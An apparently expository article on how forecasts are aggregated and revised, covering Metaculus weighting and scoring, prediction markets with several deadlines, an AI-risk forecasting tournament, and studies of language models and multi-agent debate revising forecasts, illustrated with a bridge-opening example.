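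The project also compared polls with markets. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), more than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to a market or a poll and forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market once a formula discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and adjusted the confidence of the combined forecast. Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, told Penn Almanac that in theory markets should "always win". Penn Today reported that the comparison left out the project's superforecasters, the top 2% of its participants.

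The winning polls combined teamwork with all three adjustments, so the comparison does not measure how much discounting old answers helped on its own. The timing of the advantage matters more to the official, because it was largest at the start of long questions, when she has to decide about ferries.

The public platform Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of forecasts, according to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). A fixed share drops the same proportion of older forecasts however much the news has changed. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, propose estimating when the forecasts last changed. They start by assuming that such a change occurs about once in every ten forecasts. For each past moment, they then check whether the forecasts before and after it are spread differently between 0 and 1. They weight each forecast by the probability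 that it came after the latest change.

One example is a question from 2017 about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. In early August, a burst of new forecasts came in higher than the old ones. The method gave forecasts made after that burst weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones less than 0.25. It outperformed the standard rules across 650 questions. However, it does not use the forecasters' identities, so a group of optimistic newcomers could have the same effect as good news.

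### Weights and scores on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses only each person's latest forecast and by default leaves out AI forecasters. It numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, weights the nth in proportion to e^√n, and publishes the weighted median. With 100 forecasters, the newest 13 have just over half the weight, so if all 13 are above 60%, the published figure is too.

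By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast if the forecaster has not changed or reaffirmed it for 10% of the question's lifetime, which is ten days on a 100-day question about the bridge. She then stops earning a score until she forecasts again.

The scoring rules reward people for keeping their answers current. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a five-day question that resolves yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then predicts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. Her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, on a scale where 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Her final score is their average, 27.

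Questions with a deadline need one more rule, because they can end early only if the answer is yes. Suppose it is 1 May, and the bridge has a 20% chance of opening at the end of May and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of opening at the end of June. The honest forecast that it will open by the end of June is 36%. If Metaculus averaged scores only until the answer was known, a May forecast would make up the whole score if the bridge opened in May, but only half if the question ran through June. An opening in May would then count twice as much as it should, and a forecast of about 47% would have the best expected score.

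Metaculus avoids this by scoring every day after an early resolution as zero and including those days in the average. The drawback is that someone who correctly predicts an early opening receives a small score.

### Small steps

How people revise their forecasts is a clue to how accurate they are. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 of the tournament's questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to re-enter their earlier answer or to make rare, large changes. For example, someone who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and then 9% has confirmed her forecast once and changed it twice, by an average of 28 percentage points.

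Frequent updating and small revisions seem to be linked to accuracy for different reasons. Frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. People who made small revisions owed their advantage to better first forecasts, so a small revision is partly a sign that someone started close to the right answer. Telling a forecaster who is badly wrong to make small revisions might only keep her wrong for longer.

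The researchers also ran an experiment in which they gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. They wrote in Scientific American that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent revisions and was more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* attributes part of the gain in accuracy to the smaller revisions, based on a statistical analysis. But training may also have improved the first forecasts, which would leave less to revise.

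The finding about confirmations may not apply to Metaculus. In the tournament, an old forecast stayed in force automatically, so re-entering it had no effect on the score. On Metaculus, a forecaster has to reaffirm her answer to keep earning points, so a careful forecaster will do this regularly even when she has nothing new to add.

### News, new forecasters and the calendar

The poll's figure for the bridge can fall from 60% to 50% just because different people are answering, though the official will probably assume that bad news has arrived. Metaculus gives the example of three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20%, whose median is 60%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, although nobody has learned anything. The official can detect this by recalculating both figures using only the people who had a forecast in force on both dates. In this example, that gives 50% for both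 dates.

The forecast probability can also fall because time has passed without the event. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within twelve months and thinks its chance of happening in the next month stays the same until it happens. The chance of no event in the whole year is 0.7, so the chance of no event in half a year is √0.7, or about 0.84. If six months pass without the event, the probability for the remaining six is about 16%. With a share s of the period left, the probability is 1 − 0.7^s.

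| Months without the event | Probability for the rest of the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 9 | 9% |
| 11 | 3% |

This steady decline is compatible with the martingale property. The event has a 16% chance of happening in the first half of the year, which would send the forecast to 100%, and an 84% chance of not happening by then, which would lower the forecast to 16%. The average is still 30%. Most people who watch such a question will see the forecast drift down for months and may wrongly conclude that the forecasters were slow to react.

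Stale answers to these questions are therefore biased. On a one-year question, a forecaster who still says 30% after six uneventful months has in effect doubled her estimate of the monthly risk, probably without meaning to. Expiry limits this bias, since Metaculus would withdraw an untouched 30% after about five weeks, when it should have fallen only to 27.5%. The poll's operator could instead keep old answers and lower them by the formula.

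The formula suits only events that could happen at any time, such as a resignation or an earthquake. If the contractor plans to open the bridge in mid-June, the forecast should hold steady until then and fall quickly with each day of delay.

### Whether something will happen, and when

An official who asks about several deadlines can see whether a forecast has changed about if an event will happen or about when. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to Polymarket, which often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a contract that paid if the US struck Iran by 28 February cost 20 cents. The contract for 31 March cost 63 cents, and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders therefore put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75%. If there was a strike by then, they put the chance that it would come by 28 February at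 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. The strike took place on 28 February.

The February contract fell from near 60 cents at the end of January to 7 cents the day before the strike. Contracts with deadlines a month or more after the strike were still above 50 cents, so traders had mostly changed their minds about the date. News that made any strike unlikely would have lowered the later contracts too. Anyone who followed only the February contract would have thought the danger had passed.

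Fan and colleagues used 282 such series on geopolitical events to measure how much information prices add about each part. Their benchmark for whether an event would happen was the usual frequency of similar events. Their benchmark for timing was the market's own probability for the last deadline, spread over the period at a constant daily rate, as in the table above. Prices added 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and only 0.04 bits about when (one bit is the information in a fair coin toss). About one eighth of the information therefore concerned timing, but that share is uncertain because the margin of error includes zero. Prices did better than a second timing benchmark, based on how quickly such events usually happen, but that benchmark was worse than the constant rate.

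Nearly all the timing information appeared on days when the market already gave the event at least a 50% chance. For the 42 events where the economists could infer a most likely date from prices one day before the event, that date was still a median of 18 days too late.

They also report that, one day before the first news report, only 56% of 193 unscheduled events had a price of at least 50 cents, compared with all 51 of the central-bank decisions they examined. The 56% figure alone does not show that the prices were wrong, because it covers only events that happened. If each of many possible attacks has a 30% chance, the correct price for each is 30 cents, so even the attacks that occur will have been priced below 50 cents.

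Reading all the deadlines together improved warnings about the next seven days. With the alarm set to catch half of the events, 26.5% of warnings were right, compared with 21.1% for a single contract. A poll could copy the method by asking for the chance that the bridge opens by 31 May, by 30 June and by 31 July. If only the first two figures fall, forecasters expect a delay, and a few weeks of ferries may be enough. If all three fall, forecasters think a delay past July has become more likely, and the official may need more than a few weeks of ferries.

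### Why busy questions have worse scores

*Small steps to accuracy* suggests that frequent revision is a good sign, but *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. It measured how far Metaculus's published forecasts moved in the second half of each question's life. Over 1,374 resolved questions, movement had a correlation of 0.26 with the Brier score, so forecasts that moved more tended to be less accurate. One reader wondered whether updating on Metaculus was useless or even harmful.

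Others replied that hard questions attract surprising news, so forecasts on them move more and score worse. Augenblick and Rabin's identity makes this exact, because for a rational forecaster who starts at p, expected total movement and the expected Brier score of the first forecast both equal p(1 − p). Both are about 0.05 for a question that starts at 5% and 0.25 for one that starts at 50%. Across a mixture of easy and hard questions, movement and bad scores will be correlated even if every revision is perfect.

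The analysis found almost the same correlation for excess movement, which is movement beyond the fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster's excess movement averages zero on both easy and hard questions, so difficulty is a weaker explanation for the correlation. Luck can still produce it. In the example of the two coin tosses, a forecaster who sees heads on the first toss moves more than average and, on average, scores worse, although she makes no mistake.

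Testing whether revising helps requires comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same questions. For questions resolved by March 2023, the community's Brier score averaged 0.126 over the time the questions were open and was about 0.092 at resolution. The forecasts improved, but some of that improvement was easy because the answer is often obvious by the end.

There may also be some churn. Average movement was about 25% greater than the average fall in uncertainty, close to the 20% excess that Augenblick and Rabin found for individual volunteers. The analysis could not rule out rational updating, but it tested each question separately and averaged the results, and churn can rarely be detected from the forecasts on a single question.

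*Small steps to accuracy* compares different people on the same questions, which avoids the problem of some questions being harder than others. The official can therefore count frequent small revisions in a forecaster's favour, but she should not assume that a question is badly forecast because its forecasts change often.

### A tournament that tried to change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants split about equally between superforecasters and domain experts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

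The experts and superforecasters hardly converged on AI after months of argument. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The theorems about panels predict agreement between people who share a prior and a model of how evidence arises, so the lack of convergence suggests that these people did not share both.

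The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people from the two extremes. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group of experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Both groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best is expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by about one. Each group can expect the other's forecast to move, because they disagree about how the question will turn out, but a rational group cannot expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average (the forecast is a martingale).

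By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
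|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but that is not a strong reason to trust them more about AI in general. All four outcomes depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to much less than four separate tests. The experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and their optimism made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

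The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Individuals did not beat a simple rule that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-run questions to judge whose views about the long run deserved more trust, but it found no relationship between accuracy and how worried participants were about 2100.

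### Asking the same experts again

A tournament that ended in October 2022 cannot show how its participants would have reacted to later models. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month. Keeping the group fixed largely prevents changes in who answers from shifting the average, because no newcomers join, although the average can still shift if people stop answering.

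The time left before the deadline matters when a panel forecasts the arrival of some AI capability. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this 9% and the superforecasters 1%. Assuming a constant rate, an expert who learned nothing new should have lowered the 9% forecast to 4.6% halfway to the deadline. If a panel still gave 9% at that point, its members would have roughly doubled the rate at which they expected the event to arrive.

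Forecasts of a date drift in the opposite direction. If an event is equally likely to happen in any month, the median date stays the same distance ahead, so it moves a month later for every month in which nothing happens. By this standard, a median that stays at 2035 for a year has become more optimistic. But people who think progress is building towards a particular date may change their forecasts very little after a quiet year long before it.

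For questions about 2100, the passage of time alone barely changes a forecast over a few years. It would lower a 3% risk in late 2022 only to just under 2.9% by late 2026. If a panel's forecast for 2100 moves by a percentage point within a year, either its members have changed their minds or some have left.

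## Language models asked to revise a forecast after later news

A language model can answer the same question every morning, while experts on a panel may tire of it. The official could give a model each new inspection report and ask for a revised probability that the bridge will open by 30 June. This helps only if the model revises in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.

### Small models and single headlines

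Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs, each with a yes/no question from Metaculus and a news item. They used new comments by human forecasters as signs that news had arrived, then searched for articles from the week before each comment and kept the one that most resembled the comment.

Each model made two forecasts on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain). The first prompt contained the question and its starting date, and the second added a later date and the news item. The researchers compared the model's change with the change in Metaculus's community forecast. They did not compare it with the final outcome, because a good revision can move a forecast further from what eventually happens. If a bridge fails an inspection in April but still opens in June, forecasters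 were right to lower their estimates of a June opening in April.

The table shows how often a model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change).

| Model | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | With reasoning training and all earlier news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.7% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.0% | 35.3% | 32.4% |
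| Llama, 8 billion | 22.0% | 33.6% | 30.1% |

Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so even the best model barely beat chance. The two larger reasoning models did better, at 47% and 49%, when the researchers asked only for the direction, not probabilities. However, both leaned towards "no change", which is a good guess when the crowd rarely moves.

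The size of the models' revisions typically differed from the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond too little, but their measure squares the differences, so it doesn't show whether the models moved too little or too much. They also convert the crowd's probabilities to a different scale, on which a rise from 50% to 90% becomes a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. A model that made the same revision as the crowd would therefore appear wrong by 20 points. The results on direction are easier to interpret, though they have a similar problem. A crowd that moves from 60% to 61% counts as moving up, while a model with a ten-step scale must move a whole step or not at all.

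The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. They saw one headline, while the crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, including the passage of time. Adding all the earlier headlines, which should have reduced this disadvantage, made the two larger models worse. With the added headlines, the 7-billion-parameter model, when asked only for the direction, wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest headline. The crowd is also an imperfect reference. Metaculus keeps counting old forecasts until they expire, so the crowd's forecast may lag behind the news.

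### Larger models and three months of news

These models are tiny by 2026 standards. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones by replaying the news from 24 December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools and decide what to do next. Each day they could search articles published up to that date and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The questions were open-ended, and an agent could divide its probability among up to five answers.

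GPT 5.5 made the best forecasts on the first day and kept improving as news arrived. By the end, the answer it rated most likely was correct for 25% of the questions. Two open-weight models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, improved only when the researchers added forecasting guidelines and a memory for each question. In early runs, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without revising them, until the researchers changed the prompt. EvolveCast could not have revealed this failure because it prompts models for every revision.

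Some of the questions also had markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5 moved ahead of the market on the winners of the Super Bowl and the Portuguese run-off election, but lagged behind it on Nepal's next prime minister. On the Grammy awards and a British constituency election, its forecasts were much worse than the market's. These examples are too few to show whether the model is late on average.

Other tests have found that models revise too much in some cases and too little in others. Akke and colleagues found that the five frontier models they tested overreacted to new laboratory data even when the prompt hid the chemistry, so the models' knowledge of the chemicals cannot be the whole explanation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports the opposite error in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose revisions in repeated games were about the right size at first but became too small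 as play went on. A uniform adjustment, such as making every revision a fifth larger, therefore cannot correct a model's forecasts.

### When a belief predicts its own revision

Both EvolveCast and the replay need something to compare a model with, either a crowd or an outcome. The Martingale Score of He and colleagues needs neither. Because a rational forecast is a martingale, its present value should not help anyone predict the next change. The researchers record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

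change in belief = M × (belief before) + c + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which averages zero for a rational forecaster. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move back from the extremes, as they would if the model kept overreacting and then correcting itself.

Suppose a model considers four questions about the bridge.

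| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The average earlier belief is 0.5. Multiplying each change by the earlier belief minus 0.5 and adding up the results gives 0.03. Dividing that by 0.20, the sum of the squared differences from 0.5, gives M = 0.15. Four questions could produce such a slope by chance, so He and colleagues used more than 100 for each combination of model, prompt and subject.

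They tested six models on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and deciding from a paper's reviews whether a conference should accept it. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and estimated that model's belief at each step. The scores below are for step-by-step reasoning without special instructions.

| Model | Forecasting | Opinions | Paper review |
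|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Only GPT-4o's forecasting score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all prompts, the average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are for a single step, and the effect can build up. If two forecasts start at 0.2 and 0.8 and the score stays at 0.037, the expected gap grows from 0.60 to 0.86 after ten steps, without any news. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score across tasks, from 0.075 to 0.072.

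In forecasting, the more entrenched combinations of model and prompt also had worse Brier scores. Those with M near zero scored slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, and those with M around 0.04 scored worse than the constant forecast. This is a correlation across these combinations, so it doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

A score of zero does not guarantee good revision either. A model that added ten points to every forecast would have a slope of zero, because the constant c would absorb the change. Another error can go unnoticed when a model forecasts a number, such as weeks of delay. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives an example in which the forecaster's average estimate always moves correctly, but the probabilities around it are wrong.

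Measurement errors can also lower the score. If the judge records a belief of 0.6 as 0.7 and then records the same belief correctly, the belief appears to have fallen from a high value. Akke and colleagues show that such errors push M below zero even for a rational model. The positive scores in the table are therefore more likely to understate entrenchment than to result from measurement errors.

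Developers can train models to do better on such tests. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for self-consistency sharply reduced martingale violations. But a model that never changes its forecast also passes, so the official would also want to see the Brier score improve.

### Agents that rewrite their own summary

Two designs from 2026 have the model keep a written summary of its current view, called a belief state, and rewrite it as evidence comes in. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that takes up to ten steps per question. At each step it searches the web or uses another tool, and updates a form that lists its probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open.

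Murphy compared this agent with one that made the same kinds of searches and kept all the results in its prompt, but had no form to fill in. He tested them on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and averaged five runs per question. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

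| Model | Score without belief state | Gain, all questions | Gain, market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

GPT-5.4's small losses could be due to chance. For the Gemini models, nearly all the gain came from questions where the prompt included a market price or crowd forecast. Copying that number would have scored 81.5 on these questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than that without a belief state, scoring 78.9 even after doing research, but scored 84.2 with one.

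The belief state may therefore have helped partly by keeping the model's forecast close to a good starting point. The typical spread between runs on market questions also fell, from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points. In Murphy's main comparison, which used a slightly different set-up, the agent beat the copied number by 2.3 points on market questions, too little to rule out luck. Over all 400 questions, it beat a baseline without a language model by 3.4 points, which is unlikely to be luck. This baseline copied the market price or crowd forecast where there was one, and otherwise used how often similar questions had resolved yes.

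The agent may not need its old search results once it has summarized them in a belief state. In a smaller test, Murphy kept only the belief state and the newest result, and the agent scored 2.4 points higher than with the full history. The margin of error on that difference includes zero, so the test gives no sign that discarding the old results does harm, but doesn't establish that it helps.

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster revises its probability in words and, despite its name, does not calculate with Bayes' rule. Murphy also tried a version that does. A model rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula turned the two ratings into a change in the odds. Ratings of 8 and 4 multiply the odds by 8.5/4.5, which raises a forecast of 50% to 65%. This version worked best when Murphy shrank each change in log odds to about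 a third of its size, so that the same ratings raised the forecast only to 56%. One reason to shrink the changes is that search results often repeat each other. Even the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the original agent.

The second design, DeepForecaster, lets the agent decide when to summarise. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, gave the agent a "fold" tool, which it typically uses after finishing one line of research. The agent writes down its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, what it has searched for and what it still has to check. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and its notes. Each time it folds, the agent replaces its old probabilities and adds any new evidence to what it has already recorded.

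Adding the fold tool to an untrained 35-billion-parameter model lowered its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved between 31 August and 5 September 2026. The researchers then trained the model on examples of good folding and then used reinforcement learning, in which another model graded the research without knowing the outcome. The best trained version scored 0.147. Training therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the tool, although the tool made it possible to grade each stretch of research separately. The market price scored 0.134, beating every agent in the comparison, including one based on GPT-5.5, which scored 0.205.

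### When more research stops helping

Chai and colleagues recorded the probability at every fold, which shows how accuracy changed during the research. For the best version, the average Brier score fell from 0.177 at the first fold to 0.147 at the last on the Polymarket questions, and from 0.200 to 0.160 on ForecastBench. Both scores hardly changed over the last quarter of the folds.

More research can also make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. Another trained version's average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. An agent that stops researching once its confidence is high enough would have moved closer to stopping, even though its forecasts had not improved.

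The agents' largest revisions did not always follow from fresh news. One agent put the chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a given week at 98%, because it had found a report of a higher price. It then found that only share prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and that the market's own price favoured "no". It lowered its forecast to 45%, and the answer was no. Chai and colleagues describe another agent that raised its forecast from 4% to 95%, partly because it had found a high price on Polymarket. An official who wants an agent's second opinion on a market should therefore check whether the agent has seen that market's price.

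In one of Murphy's runs, the agent revised its forecast without a new search result. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecast went from 50% to 5%, then to 65%, where it stayed through several inconclusive searches. Just before submitting, the agent combined two earlier findings, which suggested that the site used fixed map images and would be slow to change them. It submitted 28%, and the answer was no. Including the final step from 28% to zero, the squared changes add up to 0.78, about three times the starting uncertainty of 0.25. The agent's last revision was still a good one, and it missed the point about the maps in the other four runs.

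In both designs, the agent researches a question in one session, so the evidence it finds is new to it but already public. To follow the bridge from March to June, it would have to carry its notes from day to day, as the agents in the news replay did. Goel and colleagues found that models sometimes treated their own earlier notes as established facts and became overconfident. The official could have the agent date every entry and occasionally ask a fresh copy of the agent to forecast from the original documents. If the two forecasts differ widely, she can check whether an old note caused the difference.

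## Debates among language models: what another round changes

The official could also ask several language models to discuss the bridge. Two quite different procedures are called debate. In the first, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, the models debate before a judge. In the second, multi-agent debate, each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the verdict, without a judge. In both procedures, the official has to decide how many rounds to pay for.

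Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain conditions, a round of debate among copies of one model leaves each copy, on average, exactly as likely to be right as before. This is a theoretical reason to skip such rounds entirely.

### Why exchanging answers may teach nothing

Choi and colleagues represent a model's belief as a weight for each possible answer. A model with a weight of 3 on "yes" and 2 on "no" answers "yes" with probability 3/5. The answer is random because language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. (Formally, the model draws its answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, then draws an answer.) After each round, every model adds 1 to an answer's weight for each participant, including itself, that gave that answer.

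The theorem needs a symmetry condition: a model's probability for the correct answer must equal the average probability among the participants whose answers it reads. This holds if identical copies all read each other. Let S be a copy's total weight, p its probability for the correct answer and N the number of copies. The correct answer then has weight pS, and on average Np of the N copies give it, so the expected probability after the round is

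(pS + Np)/(S + N) = p.

A round can strengthen one model's belief in the correct answer if the others are better informed, but listening to that model then tends to weaken theirs. If every model reads all the others and all start with the same total weight, the group's average belief in the correct answer still does not change.

The probability of the correct answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that another round leaves it unchanged on average. A rational forecast is also a martingale, but only when averaged over the possible outcomes, whereas Choi and colleagues hold the correct answer fixed. With the answer fixed, rational belief in it should rise on average whenever there is something to learn. Suppose a forecast gives a bridge a 0.5 probability of opening on time, and an inspection will move that to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. If the bridge will in fact open on time,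 the good result has a probability of 0.8, and the average forecast after the inspection is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the theorem there is no such rise, so the models' revisions bring them no closer to the correct answer on average.

### One round with five copies

Suppose the bridge will open by 30 June, and five copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on "yes" and 2 on "no".

| Copies that say "yes" | Probability | Each copy's belief in "yes" afterwards |
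|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

The average belief is still 0.6 after the round, but the accuracy of a majority vote falls from 68.3% to 66.7%. Before the round, the five answers are independent, so their errors partly cancel. Afterwards, all five copies have read the same answers, so chance errors in those answers affect every vote.

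Each round changes the models' beliefs less than the last, because it adds five answers to a growing total. Choi and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The mix of colours settles at a proportion that depends on chance in the early draws. Models in such a debate can likewise converge without becoming more accurate.

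### Debate against a simple vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of two small open models on seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
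| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the whole advantage of voting over debate came from the two mathematics tests. On simple arithmetic, a vote without debate was right 99% of the time, compared with 67% for a vote after five rounds of debate. On the other five tests, Qwen averaged 70.3% with two rounds of debate and 69.1% with voting. Llama did better with voting on those five tests as well. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about 1.5 percentage points of each other on four benchmarks.

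Some earlier studies may have reported gains from debate because of faulty scoring. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract Qwen's final answers to school mathematics problems, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told the models to put their answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%.

The theorem explains why debate doesn't help, but it is less good at explaining why debate sometimes lowers accuracy. Choi and colleagues call the accuracy of individual copies "essentially flat" over the rounds, and on most tests it was. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth. On arithmetic, a copy working alone was right 81% of the time, while copies in the debate averaged 54% in the first round. Neither drop looks like a martingale, whose expected value stays constant.

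### Giving correct answers more influence

A round of debate can improve accuracy if correct answers influence the models more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested how much this could achieve by letting any Qwen copy that reached the correct answer keep it for good. Average accuracy rose to 83% after five rounds, but this method requires already knowing the answers. In a more practical version, each copy adopted the previous majority answer 30% of the time. Accuracy after two rounds was 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below a plain vote.

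Stated confidence might substitute for knowing the correct answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each model attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to its answer. They prove that this raises belief in the correct answer on average if more confident answers are more often right. In the five-copy example, if correct answers are given a weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the average belief rises from 0.60 to 0.64 in one round. It would not rise on average if the copies were as confident when wrong as when right.

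Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state realistic confidence and to take into account the confidence stated by other models. They also tried starting debates from more varied answers. The table shows their results, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 70.3% | 66.7% |
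| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied start and training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of confidence because both use trained models and a varied start. There, confidence adds about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

A varied start works differently, by changing the answers a debate begins with. The theorem still holds, so the rounds that follow still have no tendency to move towards the truth. The software samples ten answers and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. Choosing for variety can also make the starting point worse. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong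 in different ways, the software picks three right answers and two wrong ones, while a random choice would include four right ones on average. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that more variety never lowers the chance of success.

Models can check the arguments they read as well as count answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting each model give extra weight to answers after a private critique. If the critique favours the correct answer more than the model's current belief does, the model's belief in that answer tends to rise. Suppose each critique in the five-copy example adds a weight of 1, of which 0.8 goes to the correct answer on average. The first round then raises the average belief in the correct answer by 1.8 percentage points. If the critique keeps the same advantage over current belief, the next two rounds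 add only 1.2 and 0.9 points, because the total weight keeps growing.

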